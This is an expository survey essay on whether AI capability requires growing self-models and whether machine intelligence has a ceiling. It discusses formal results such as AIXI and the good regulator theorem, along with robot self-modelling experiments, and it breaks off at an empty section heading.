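# Whether intelligence and self-modelling grow together, and whether machine intelligence has an upper limit

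## What the two questions ask

Machine intelligence, in the broad sense, is an artificial system's ability to do well at many different tasks. A self-model is a system's representation of its own body, abilities, internal states or place in the world. It differs from a world model, which predicts how the system's surroundings will respond to an action, but the distinction isn't sharp because a machine that acts in the world is also part of it.

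The first question is whether a system needs, or at least tends to acquire, a richer model of itself as it becomes more capable. The second is whether any principle limits how intelligent a machine can be. Each question makes sense without the other, but people have linked them by arguing that if growing intelligence requires growing self-knowledge, and self-knowledge has limits, then intelligence does too. Whether this argument holds depends on which meanings of "intelligence", "self-model", "grow together" and "limit" it uses, since each term has several.

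### Intelligence as performance and intelligence as learning

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions that psychologists had given over the previous century and found the same elements in most of them: an individual, an environment that the individual does not fully know, and a goal. They condensed these into one definition: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their scheme, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, which can be as simple as a coin-guessing game, and it returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's intelligence is the total reward it can expect, averaged over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more.

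Because of the emphasis on breadth, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below a very simple program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. The simple program learns easy patterns in almost any environment, while Deep Blue only plays chess.

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, but they do not require an agent to have any particular capacity or internal process. Their definition therefore does not require a self-model, which leaves the question of whether intelligence and self-modelling grow together open to evidence.

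Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that performance alone is a poor guide to intelligence. Engineers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer general intelligence, because the person had to use it to learn the game. They can't infer the same of a chess program, because its skill reflects the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill over a stated range of tasks, allowing for how far the new situations differ from the practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

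The two definitions are closer than the dispute suggests. The Legg-Hutter measure counts reward from the first moment, so an agent that learns slowly scores lower. The sharper disagreement is about the range of tasks. Legg and Hutter want one absolute scale for all agents. Chollet argues that we can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks relevant to humans, and that "universal" intelligence is an unsound goal. He does not claim that his is the one true definition, and a speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. The performance sense is the better default, since it applies to a finished system however much training it needed.

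The choice matters for the question of limits, though. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Towell agrees that intelligence is unlike height but thinks the rest is mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right, a perfectly efficient learner could still gain skill from more experience, so a bound on efficiency would not limit performance.

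Under the performance definition, the best agent is AIXI, which Hutter devised some years before the measure. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It updates the weights after each observation. Before each action, it works through all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run this procedure; real systems can only approximate it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, with two qualifications. First, AIXI does best on average over all the environments, so another agent could beat it in a particular one. Second, AIXI is uncomputable while all its hypotheses are computable, so none of them contains AIXI. AIXI therefore cannot consider itself part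 of the world it acts in, although the paper also points to recent work that extends the theory to agents that can. Theorists call an agent "embedded" if it is part of the environment it reasons about, as every real machine is.

### Four models a robot can have of itself

A household robot that carries laundry could have a model of its body that includes how far its arm extends, how wide it is when carrying a basket, and where its gripper ends up when its elbow turns thirty degrees. With this model, the robot can work out before it moves whether it will fit between the table and the wall.

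A robot's model of its abilities predicts which tasks it will get right. Its arm may reach all four corners of a fitted sheet, yet the robot may still fail to fold the sheet four times out of five. The body model doesn't include this failure rate, but a robot that represents it can ask for help or leave the sheet until last.

The robot's internal states are different again. They include its battery charge, its current plan, and how confident its vision system is about the label it has given the object on the counter. If the robot says it is unsure whether the object is a glass, that counts as introspection only if the statement depends on the vision system's confidence. A robot could say the same thing just because machines of its type often mistake glasses for jars. It would be right fairly often without having any access to its own internal state.

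To predict how others will react to it, the robot must also represent itself as they see it, including what they expect it to do next. For example, the owner moves her coffee when the robot approaches, the cat leaves the room, and the toddler has learned that the robot stops whenever somebody stands in front of it. Such a model would let the robot infer that a technician was testing it.

A system can have one of these models without the others. A robot with an excellent model of its arm may have no model of its owner's expectations, and a chatbot has no arm to model but could have the other three. So a finding about one kind of self-model can't be applied to another without further argument. Self-prediction, or forecasting one's own future actions or outputs, tends to draw on several of these models at once. For example, what the robot will be doing at noon depends on its current plan, how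 long it takes to do the dishes, and whether the owner thinks it needs supervision.

Behaviour that suits a system's body or abilities does not show that the system represents them. Perhaps the robot never scrapes a door frame only because its training penalised scrapes, and it has no representation of its width. An experimenter can test this by bolting a wider tray to its front. A robot that models its body and can measure the tray will change its route before the first collision, while one with only a trained reflex will have to collide a few times before it adjusts. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, raises the same difficulty about systems that talk about themselves in the first person, and argues that behaviour alone cannot determine whether their words come from a lasting self-representation or from statistical patterns in the training data. That seems too pessimistic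 about bodies, where the tray test provides good evidence, but it is a serious problem for internal states, because the experimenter has to alter the state itself and see whether the report changes with it.

### Three readings of "grow together"

The claim that intelligence and self-modelling grow together can mean that capability requires a self-model, that a self-model is useful for capability, or that the two merely rise together. Capability here means measured performance on a stated set of tasks.

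If a self-model is necessary for a given level of capability, no system can reach that level without one. Bakshi comes close to this claim when he writes that a self-model "may be structurally required" for some forms of general intelligence, though he lists it among seventeen candidate requirements that he has not analysed in full. A single system that does well across a wide range of tasks without a self-model of the relevant kind would refute the claim. Deep Blue is too narrow to be a counterexample. Searching a capable system and finding no self-model is not enough either, since the system may have one in a form that the researchers' methods cannot detect.

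Showing that a self-model is necessary also doesn't show that it must grow. The robot's arm stays the same length while the robot learns a thousand recipes, so its body model may be necessary without ever becoming more detailed. Its model of its own abilities is a better candidate for growth, because every new recipe is one more thing it may or may not be able to cook. Anyone who claims that self-models must keep growing has to show that the next step in capability requires more self-modelling.

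The claim that a self-model is useful is weaker, since it requires only that a system performs better or learns faster with one than without. With only reflexes, the robot might still get through the day but break more plates. The natural test is to compare two versions of one system that have the same training and computing resources, where only one has the self-model. If the version without it does equally well, the claim fails for the tasks tested. The resources have to match because an added component can help simply by making the system bigger.

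Intelligence and self-modelling may also rise together without either depending on the other. A language model that learns from more text takes in more facts about everything, including language models. This is the weakest of the three readings. To find evidence against it, researchers would have to compare many systems and find that self-knowledge stayed flat or fell as capability rose. If self-knowledge rose with capability, that would fit all three readings, but taken alone it would support only this one.

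### What can have a ceiling

A ceiling is a level that nothing can exceed, and the word means little unless we specify what is limited. Tests have ceilings because nobody can score above 100 per cent. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that Chollet designed to measure learning from a few examples, was difficult for AI systems for several years. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that systems then came close to the maximum score on the first version, which prompted harder versions. It was still unclear whether high-scoring systems had learned the puzzles' rules as reusable skills, which *PotARCin* tries to measure.

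A task can have a ceiling too. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which has an optimal strategy that no amount of intelligence can improve on. Chess also has an optimal strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end of the game is computationally infeasible, so players can approach that ceiling without reaching it.

A method may have a limit well below the highest skill possible on its task, and a better method removes that limit. Chollet's formal scheme distinguishes the highest skill that any program could achieve on a task from the highest skill that a given system can reach on it after ideal training. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms improve with more computation, but on realistic learning problems they level off short of the optimum even with unlimited computation.

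Fixed resources impose a different kind of limit. Hutter imagines a simulated society that runs on a fixed amount of computing power. He thinks it implausible that intelligence there would rise far above the human level, even if the inhabitants kept improving their algorithms. Adding hardware would raise the limit for as long as physics allows it.

The last possible ceiling is on intelligence itself. It would be a level of general performance that no system could exceed by any method or with any resources. AIXI's score on the Legg-Hutter measure is such a level. Hutter compares this to chess, in that real machines could keep getting closer to the maximum without ever reaching it. He doubts that humans are already near the maximum but cannot rule it out, and Chollet sees no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as the upper bound.

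Observers can see only a plateau, where a measured curve levels off, and not a ceiling itself. Suppose the robot's success at folding sheets stops rising at 95 per cent. Perhaps one sheet in twenty is too torn to fold, the learning method cannot improve the robot any further, the processor is too slow, or the owner has stopped buying upgrades. None of these would show that machine intelligence had reached a maximum.

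### The argument that joins the questions

The argument has two premises. The first is that a system needs an ever more complete model of itself to become more capable. The second is that no system can have a complete model of itself. The conclusion is that capability must stop rising at some point.

Both premises must be tested against the evidence, and the one about need is more demanding. It requires "grow together" to mean that intelligence cannot grow without more self-modelling, and it requires that growth to continue without end. Showing that self-modelling is useful would not be enough, because a system that had gained all it could from self-modelling could still improve in other ways. AIXI is a difficult case for this premise because it scores highest on the Legg-Hutter measure but has no model of itself as part of its environment. A defender can fairly reply that AIXI is outside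 the world it acts on and has unlimited computation, so it avoids the situations in which an ordinary robot has to take account of itself. This reply limits the premise to embedded machines.

The premise about impossibility rests on proofs that a system's predictions of its own behaviour must fail in some cases. These proofs don't apply to facts about a system's body, such as the length of its arm. If the evidence that self-modelling is needed turns out to concern bodies, the two premises are about different things and no conclusion follows from combining them.

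Even if the premises match, the argument has a gap, because an incomplete self-model may be good enough. To plan its morning, the robot needs to predict that the kitchen will take forty minutes, but it doesn't need to predict every step of its own computation. A self-model can also improve indefinitely without becoming complete, just as an error that halves each year never reaches zero. The conclusion follows only if the next gain in capability requires the part that a self-model must always lack. If that part matters only for tasks in which a machine must forecast its own choices, the argument limits performance only on those tasks.

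## Proofs about whether a capable agent must model itself

A proof would be the best support for the premise that a capable machine needs a self-model. Several theorems show that an agent that performs well must have a model, but it is mainly a model of the environment. How much of the agent itself the model includes depends on the details of each proof.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) considers a system whose state varies at random, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. For a thermostat, the system is the weather, the regulator is the heating and cooling, and the outcome is the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome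 as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

Suppose that on cold days the thermostat tosses a coin to decide whether to heat the room, which makes it comfortable, or do nothing, which leaves it cold. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the action that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall. So a thermostat that keeps the temperature's entropy as low as possible never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same weather. It might still toss a coin between two actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard that as unnecessary complexity. Without the coin toss, the thermostat has exactly one response to each kind of weather.

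*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through a case with three equally likely states, which could be cold, mild and hot weather. If the regulator responds correctly to two of them and tosses a coin to choose its action in the third, the room is comfortable five days out of six and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. Replacing the coin toss with the right action reduces the entropy to zero.

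Conant and Ashby proved that the action of the best and simplest regulator is a function of the system's state. They called such a regulator a model of the system and concluded that a brain that regulates well must form models of its environment as it learns. They acknowledged that more complicated regulators could succeed equally well without being models.

This is a very weak sense of "model", because a function can give the same answer for every input. If a cellar stays at twelve degrees as long as its thermostat does nothing, then the best and simplest policy is to do nothing in all weathers, and by this definition that policy is a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make the same objection and don't accept a fixed response to each state as meaningful evidence of a model. The sense of "good" is weak too. *A Straightforward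 Explanation* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which counts as good because the temperature has very low entropy, even though the heat would kill the occupants. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer that state.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the title and summary of the original paper might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He looked for conditions under which a regulator must contain a model in a fuller sense, and found them in a setting where the regulator receives its information in two parts. For example, a household robot might look around the kitchen in the morning and learn only later, in the hall, what its owner wants. She might ask for a clean glass or want to know if the stove is off, so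 the robot must remember everything it saw that could affect its best response to any request. If it must also use as little memory as possible, it should keep nothing else.

Wentworth's proof requires the robot to respond optimally and to store as little as possible. The possible requests must also vary enough that whenever two mornings' observations justify different probabilities for the state of the kitchen, at least one request calls for different responses. The robot's memory must then be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that its observations justify, which is a model in the ordinary sense. However, no real machine is optimal, and many details of a kitchen will never affect the right response to any request.

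The modelled system in the proof can include the robot itself. If the best response to some request depends on the robot's battery charge, the robot must remember what it observed about its battery too. Wentworth's conditions therefore require a self-model to the extent that facts about the robot change what it should do, just as they do for facts about the kitchen.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that regulate themselves, as an animal does when it keeps its body temperature steady. Even for these agents, the model in the theorem is of the environment, not of the agent itself. The theorem assumes only that the agent and its environment can start in some set of acceptable joint states and never leave it. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates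 with each sensor reading.

Because the result is so general, the beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for the many simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. The beliefs also depend on which goal the observer attributes to the agent, so two observers can attribute different beliefs to the same machine. The result is therefore weak support for the claim that intelligence requires ever richer self-knowledge.

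### What long goals require an agent to learn

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result about a more substantial kind of model. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the current state in full and can eventually get from any state to any other. At each step the agent chooses from at least two actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities never change. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

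The agent receives goals, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or at any later time. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of sub-goals in it. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

Richens and colleagues count an agent as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance. Here δ is the agent's failure rate relative to a perfect agent. They make no assumptions about the agent's internal workings or training, and they don't assume that its preferences are rational.

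The proof recovers the world model from the agent's choices between incompatible alternatives. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a pancake lands back in the pan when a robot flips it. She tells the robot to flip a hundred pancakes and offers it two ways to succeed: either at most sixty land in the pan, or more than sixty do. The robot's first move commits it to one of these, and a competent robot will choose the more likely one. She then repeats this with other thresholds. If the robot's choice switches when the threshold is about seventy, a flip must succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter can work out this probability from the robot's choices even if the robot doesn't store it anywhere.

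Longer goals make the estimate more precise because the success rate over a thousand flips strays less from 70 per cent than the rate over ten. Competence matters because a careless robot may choose the less likely alternative when the two are nearly even, which blurs the switching point. Both effects appear in the theorem. If the true probability of a transition is *p*, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

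√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.7 and an agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one, the formula limits the error to about 0.09 for goals of depth 100 and about 0.009 for goals of depth 10,000. At the greater depth, the choices of even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must determine the probability to within about 0.02. For agents that are almost perfect, the error shrinks faster as goals lengthen.

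For rare events, the error limit can exceed the probability being estimated. If a transition happens once in a thousand attempts, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 100 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. A robot can therefore be very competent and still have no useful estimate of how often the pan handle snaps.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is optimal at every goal it must reach with its first action, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. If a robot prefers pushing a door to pulling it, an observer can infer that pushing is at least as likely to open it. But pushing could work nearly always or hardly ever, as long as pulling is no better. To choose between long courses of action, the robot has to compare chances in finer detail, so its choices reveal how large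 those chances are.

The paper also reports a test of the method in a small simulated environment with twenty states and five actions. Agents were trained on increasing amounts of random experience, and the method was then used to estimate the environment's transition probabilities from their choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and their average error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that do meet its conditions. This is encouraging, but the test environment was much simpler than a real one such as a kitchen.

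The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that a machine doesn't need an internal model because it can use the world itself. Richens and colleagues describe him as holding that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations. They grant that the success of systems trained without an explicit model has largely supported his view, but they also cite evidence that such systems learn implicit models.

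The theorem and Brooks's view conflict less than they seem to. Brooks denied the need for explicit representations, whereas the theorem concerns information that the agent's choices encode, and it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem also doesn't cover machines that only react to their surroundings or have one fixed routine. The two views do conflict over machines that can pursue many long goals. Looking at the world again isn't enough for these machines. The agent in the theorem already sees the whole state of its environment at every step, but seeing where a pancake is doesn't tell it how likely the pancake is to land in the pan.

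Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents must learn how the world works. They add that an agent isn't guaranteed to generalise to long tasks in domains whose dynamics it can't feasibly learn. If so, the difficulty of predicting the world limits capability, but this limit has nothing to do with self-reference. The proof covers only agents that observe their whole environment, and they leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden parts of it.

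### How much of the agent is in the model

The recovered model covers what would happen if the agent took each action in each state. For a robot, much of that is about its body. If the state includes the position of its arm, the model must predict where the arm will go when the elbow motor turns. If the state includes the battery's charge, the model must predict how much of it climbing the stairs will use. So the theorem does show that such a robot needs one kind of self-model, which must predict the effects of the robot's movements more accurately for longer goals and higher success rates.

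But that growth has a limit in a finite environment with fixed probabilities. The estimates can become as accurate as any goal requires, leaving nothing more to learn about the arm.

The recovered model doesn't include the agent's own decision process. For example, two robots might have identical bodies and identical kitchens, but one always washes the dishes first and the other always starts with the laundry. If both are competent at the same long goals, the method recovers the same probabilities from each, within the permitted error. Because the model is the same for both robots, it can't include how either of them decides. It gives the likely result of washing the dishes, but not whether the robot will wash them.

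Someone who had both the recovered probabilities and the robot's complete policy could calculate how often the robot would succeed at a task. But the theorem doesn't require the robot to make this calculation or represent the answer, so it doesn't show that the robot models its own abilities.

A related theorem may go a little further. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, which represents what causes what and not only what follows what. If those changes include changes to the robot's body, such as a wider tray bolted to its front, the model would presumably have to cover the body as well. It would still represent only what the robot's decisions act on, not how the robot makes those decisions.

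### AIXI and the view from outside

AIXI, the agent with the top score on the Legg-Hutter measure, is the clearest example of this pattern. It learns the effects of its actions, so if it controlled a robot arm, it would learn how the arm moves. But none of its hypotheses describes the process that chooses its actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him.

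AIXI is a counterexample to a sweeping version of the premise, because it reaches the maximum on that scale without modelling its own decision process.

AIXI, however, stands outside its environment and has unlimited computation, whereas a real robot can block its own cooling vent and overheat its processor. Wyeth and Hutter accept that a real general intelligence would presumably need to account for its computations being subject to the laws of physics. A real robot also needs time to think. Even with an excellent model of the stove, it may fail to stop a pot from boiling over if it doesn't account for how long its own planning takes.

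The reply is good, but it narrows the premise considerably. Even among embedded machines, the premise now applies only to tasks in which the machine's own computation affects the result. When a machine proves a theorem or folds a sheet, its computation affects the result mainly through how long it takes, and a rough estimate of that time may be enough. A machine is more likely to need detailed self-prediction when it deals with other agents, especially agents trying to predict it.

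### Agents that predict their own actions

Catt and colleagues (2023) devised a variant of AIXI called Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. As Wyeth and Hutter describe it, Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead and predicts its own later behaviour to estimate the total reward that each immediate action would lead to. This self-prediction replaces some of the search through possible future choices that ordinary AIXI has to do. The theory applies only if the policies that Self-AIXI considers include an optimal one. Theorists can guarantee this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

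Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it learns nothing about its environment by learning about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its agents form hypotheses about whole universes, each containing the agent and its environment, and predict their own actions along with their observations. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, their predictions converge on the truth, even when that universe contains other learning agents.

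In such a universe, an agent's own behaviour can be evidence about others. For example, two AI systems may be copies of the same base model, or may have separately reached the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that gives simpler universes more weight will always expect some connection between itself and its environment. A universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe because one description can cover several of them. Where the similarities are real, agents that use them make more accurate predictions on average than agents that consider themselves separate from the world.

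The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how this can change a decision. Two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. With standard payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that takes its twin's choice as given will defect, because defecting gets it 2 more if the twin cooperates and 1 more if the twin defects. The twin reasons the same way, so both get 1.

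An agent that models itself as part of the universe can treat its own choice as evidence of what its twin will do. Let *p* be the probability that the twin makes the same choice. Cooperation then brings 3 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3*p*. Defection brings 1 with probability *p* and 5 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4*p*. Cooperation is better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, or when *p* exceeds 5/7 (about 71 per cent). With an exact copy, *p* is 1, so cooperation brings 3 and defection brings 1. If the other agent is less similar and makes the same choice only 60 per cent of the time, defection is better, with an expected payoff of 2.6 compared with 1.8 for cooperation.

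Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the strongest evidence of a good outcome, so it favours cooperation. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. Since the agent's choice doesn't cause its twin's, a causal theorist would say that the cooperator scores one or two points less than it would by defecting, whatever the twin does. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential theory for embedded agents. An evidential theorist can add that two cooperating twins score three times as much as two defecting ones.

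Even on the evidential view, the example shows that self-prediction is useful but not necessary. A machine with a built-in rule to cooperate would also earn 3 against its copy, though strangers could exploit it. To do well against both copies and strangers, an agent needs some way to judge how similar they are to it, and a self-model is one way. Meulemans and colleagues mention earlier work that instead gave agents access to each other's source code or a score for how alike they were.

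Self-prediction can also harm an agent. The simplest way to include AIXI in its own predictions is to apply its prediction method to the whole record of actions and observations, as though the same rules had produced both. Theorists had usually assumed, without proof, that the resulting agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter call it joint AIXI and proved results for and against it.

The negative result uses a simple environment in which the reward just repeats the action, so the agent gets 1 if it plays 1 and 0 if it plays 0. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct sequence of rewards falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer. That probability never drops below a fixed positive level with ordinary AIXI's method of prediction. Joint AIXI does worse because it gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its past actions well, so actions that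 follow no pattern any hypothesis can capture can disrupt what it learns about the rewards.

The positive result depends on rescaling AIXI's probabilities for the next observation to add up to one, since they may add up to less when some of the hypothetical programs stop producing output. With this correction, joint AIXI's predictions become correct in the long run in every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also chose the troublesome actions adversarially. Joint AIXI might never take those actions on its own, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice.

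These results are evidence against any simple law that more self-modelling makes an agent more capable. An agent may be harder to predict than its surroundings, and trying to predict both together can spoil a prediction of the surroundings that would have been easy by itself. Agents with reflective oracles avoid this problem, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that the version of AIXI that uses them still has unlimited computation. So these proofs don't establish how much a finite machine would gain from predicting itself, or whether the gain would justify the computation it requires.

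### When the definition includes a self-model

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) builds self-modelling into its theory of intelligence, starting from the premise that an intelligent system must model the world and its own place in it. It measures intelligence by how much a system raises the probability of outcomes that are valid in their domain but would be rare without the system. For a system that produces text, a coherent paragraph is a valid outcome that would be very rare among random strings of letters. Chattopadhyay calls the increase in probability, divided by the original probability, the lift. If a set of valid outcomes has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the system and 41 in 1,000 with it, the lift is 40.

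He presents a theorem that high lift requires accurate self-simulation. Let Φ be the share of the rare, valid outcomes that the system's internal simulation identifies, weighted by their original probability. Let α be the largest factor by which the system can multiply the probability of those outcomes. Under the theorem, the lift can't exceed (α − 1)Φ. If the simulation identifies 40 per cent of the outcomes and the system can make them at most 101 times as likely, the lift is at most 40.

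The proof assumes that outcomes the simulation misses do not become more likely. The result then follows from some short arithmetic, but the assumption rules out the cases that would count against the claim. For example, a robot with a trained reflex for catching falling glasses makes the glasses more likely to survive, though it simulates nothing.

The inequality also does not depend on the system simulating itself. The same arithmetic holds for any set of outcomes the system identifies, whether or not it represents itself while identifying them. At most, the theorem shows that a system that can promote only the outcomes it has identified must be good at identifying them. Chattopadhyay also calculates the lift and the accuracy inside the system's simulation, and he notes that success in the real world depends on whether the system can carry out the simulated plan.

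A definition can't be evidence that intelligence and self-modelling go together. If intelligence is defined to require a self-model, then every intelligent system has one, whether or not self-models improve performance. AIXI would count as unintelligent because it lacks a self-model, however well it performed. The definition leaves open whether systems that perform well on many tasks need a model of themselves.

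Chattopadhyay's measure could still help to answer the question, because calculating the lift only involves comparing probabilities with and without the system. Researchers could measure the lift of many systems, test each one separately for a self-model, and see whether self-modelling increases with lift.

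## Experiments that compare systems with and without a self-model

Experiments, unlike proofs, can show how much a real machine gains from a self-model. Researchers have tested robots, neural networks that classify images and text, and simulated agents that control their own attention, comparing versions of each with and without a self-model.

### Recovering from damage

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had no built-in description of how its parts were connected. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software generated fifteen candidate models of the body to explain the readings, and searched for the movement for which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement and the software revised the models. After sixteen rounds, it used the most accurate model to plan a way of walking. When the lower part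 of one leg came off, the robot repeated the process, produced a model with a shorter leg, and planned a new gait.

This shows that a self-model can be enough for recovery, but not that recovery requires one, because every version the researchers compared had a self-model. The versions differed only in how they chose their test movements.

Other robots recover from damage without working out what has happened to their bodies. In what *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) calls control adaptation, the robot searches directly for a policy that works in its new condition. Some start with a map of possible behaviours that engineers computed beforehand. *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for soft robots that provides no such map and gives each search method only the gait for the undamaged body and nine trials to adapt it.

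A robot can recover from some damage without a new self-model. But according to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, control adaptation often relies on the damaged robot still behaving much like a simulation of the intact one, while self-modelling can handle very large changes. A household robot with a stuck wrist may only need to try a few different grips, but if it loses its forearm, most of its old movements will fail and a new body model would be much more useful. The simulation of the intact robot is also a kind of body model, although engineers supply it and the robot doesn't update it.

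### Whether complex bodies benefit more

If intelligence requires ever more self-modelling, a self-model should become more valuable as a machine has more to control. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this idea with six simulated robots, including a four-legged "Ant" and a humanoid. It measured each body's complexity by its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of joints that can move independently.

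Each robot first moved at random. From these movements, a neural network, the self-model, learned to predict the robot's next sensor readings from its current readings and motor commands. The researchers then trained a policy for moving forward by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that favours actions leading to more reward. This training took place entirely inside the self-model, which predicted the result of each command, and the policy chose its next command from that prediction. A comparison robot had no self-model and learned directly from the simulator, using the same reinforcement learning method and the same amount of data.

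With 1,000 samples of movement, the robots with more degrees of freedom gained more from the self-model. A straight line based on degrees of freedom accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in benefit between the bodies (R² = 0.90). Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested a real four-legged robot with twelve joints, three per leg. They trained versions with and without the self-model on 6,000 samples and reported that the one with it did 3,000 per cent better.

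They then gave a new task to a simulated robot that had learned to walk. They changed the reward from forward speed to upward speed and trained a new policy inside the same self-model. The robot learned to jump without collecting more data, and it rose higher than it did with its walking policy or an untrained one. A self-model that contains no information about the task can be reused for any task that uses the same body.

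These results are good evidence that a self-model can speed up learning. They are much weaker evidence for a law relating self-models to complexity, partly because they cover only six robot bodies. Even if we treat those six as a random sample of possible robots, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the R² is about 0.36 to 0.99, by a standard approximation.

Degrees of freedom are also an imperfect measure of complexity. Every extra motor gives the learner two more sensor readings, and the robots with more joints may have been harder to keep upright. A snake-like robot with twenty joints can't fall over, so it might be easier to control than a two-legged robot with ten. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the increase in complexity alone can explain 90 per cent of the improvement, but the effect of the number of joints can't be separated from the effects of everything that changes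 with it using the correlation alone.

The 3,000 per cent gain mostly reflects how badly the comparison robot did, since it never managed to walk. If one robot moves two centimetres and another walks 62, the second has gone 3,000 per cent further. When the researchers instead started from a conventional gait that moves the legs in regular waves, the version with a self-model still walked further and straighter, but the difference was smaller.

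In an earlier study of the same kind, *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots*, Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019) calculated how much more data ordinary reinforcement learning needed to match a robot trained inside its self-model. The table gives their results as multiples of the data the self-model used.

| Simulated body | Self-model trained on 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
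| Hopper | 40 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 118 | 14.7 | 1.67 |
| Ant | 212 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid | 526 | 33.9 | 10 |

The bodies rank in the same order in every column, which supports the claim that complex bodies benefit more. But the benefit shrinks as the data grows. By 100,000 samples, the self-model reduces the data the Hopper needs by only a third, and another method has overtaken the self-model on three of the four bodies. However, the source Kwiatkowski and Lipson cite for that method describes one that also learns a model.

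The self-model therefore mainly made learning more efficient. That counts directly as intelligence on Chollet's definition, but it matters less for the performance of a finished system, since a robot without a self-model might reach the same standard after more practice. The robots with self-models also got extra practice from artificial experience. As Kwiatkowski and Lipson acknowledge, a self-model can generate an unlimited amount of it, so the policy went through more training cycles, and used more computation, for the same amount of real data.

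The experiments also compare learning with a predictive model to learning without one, which leaves it unclear whether the model has to be of the self. The network learned how the body and the ground behave together, with no boundary between them, so one could equally call it a world model, for a world that contains little except a robot. To isolate the effect of modelling the self, researchers could train robots on many floors and with many loads, and compare a learner that keeps a separate model of its body with one that has a single undivided model of the same size. If the undivided model did as well, the benefit would come from prediction in general rather than specifically from a self-model.

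### Newer robots

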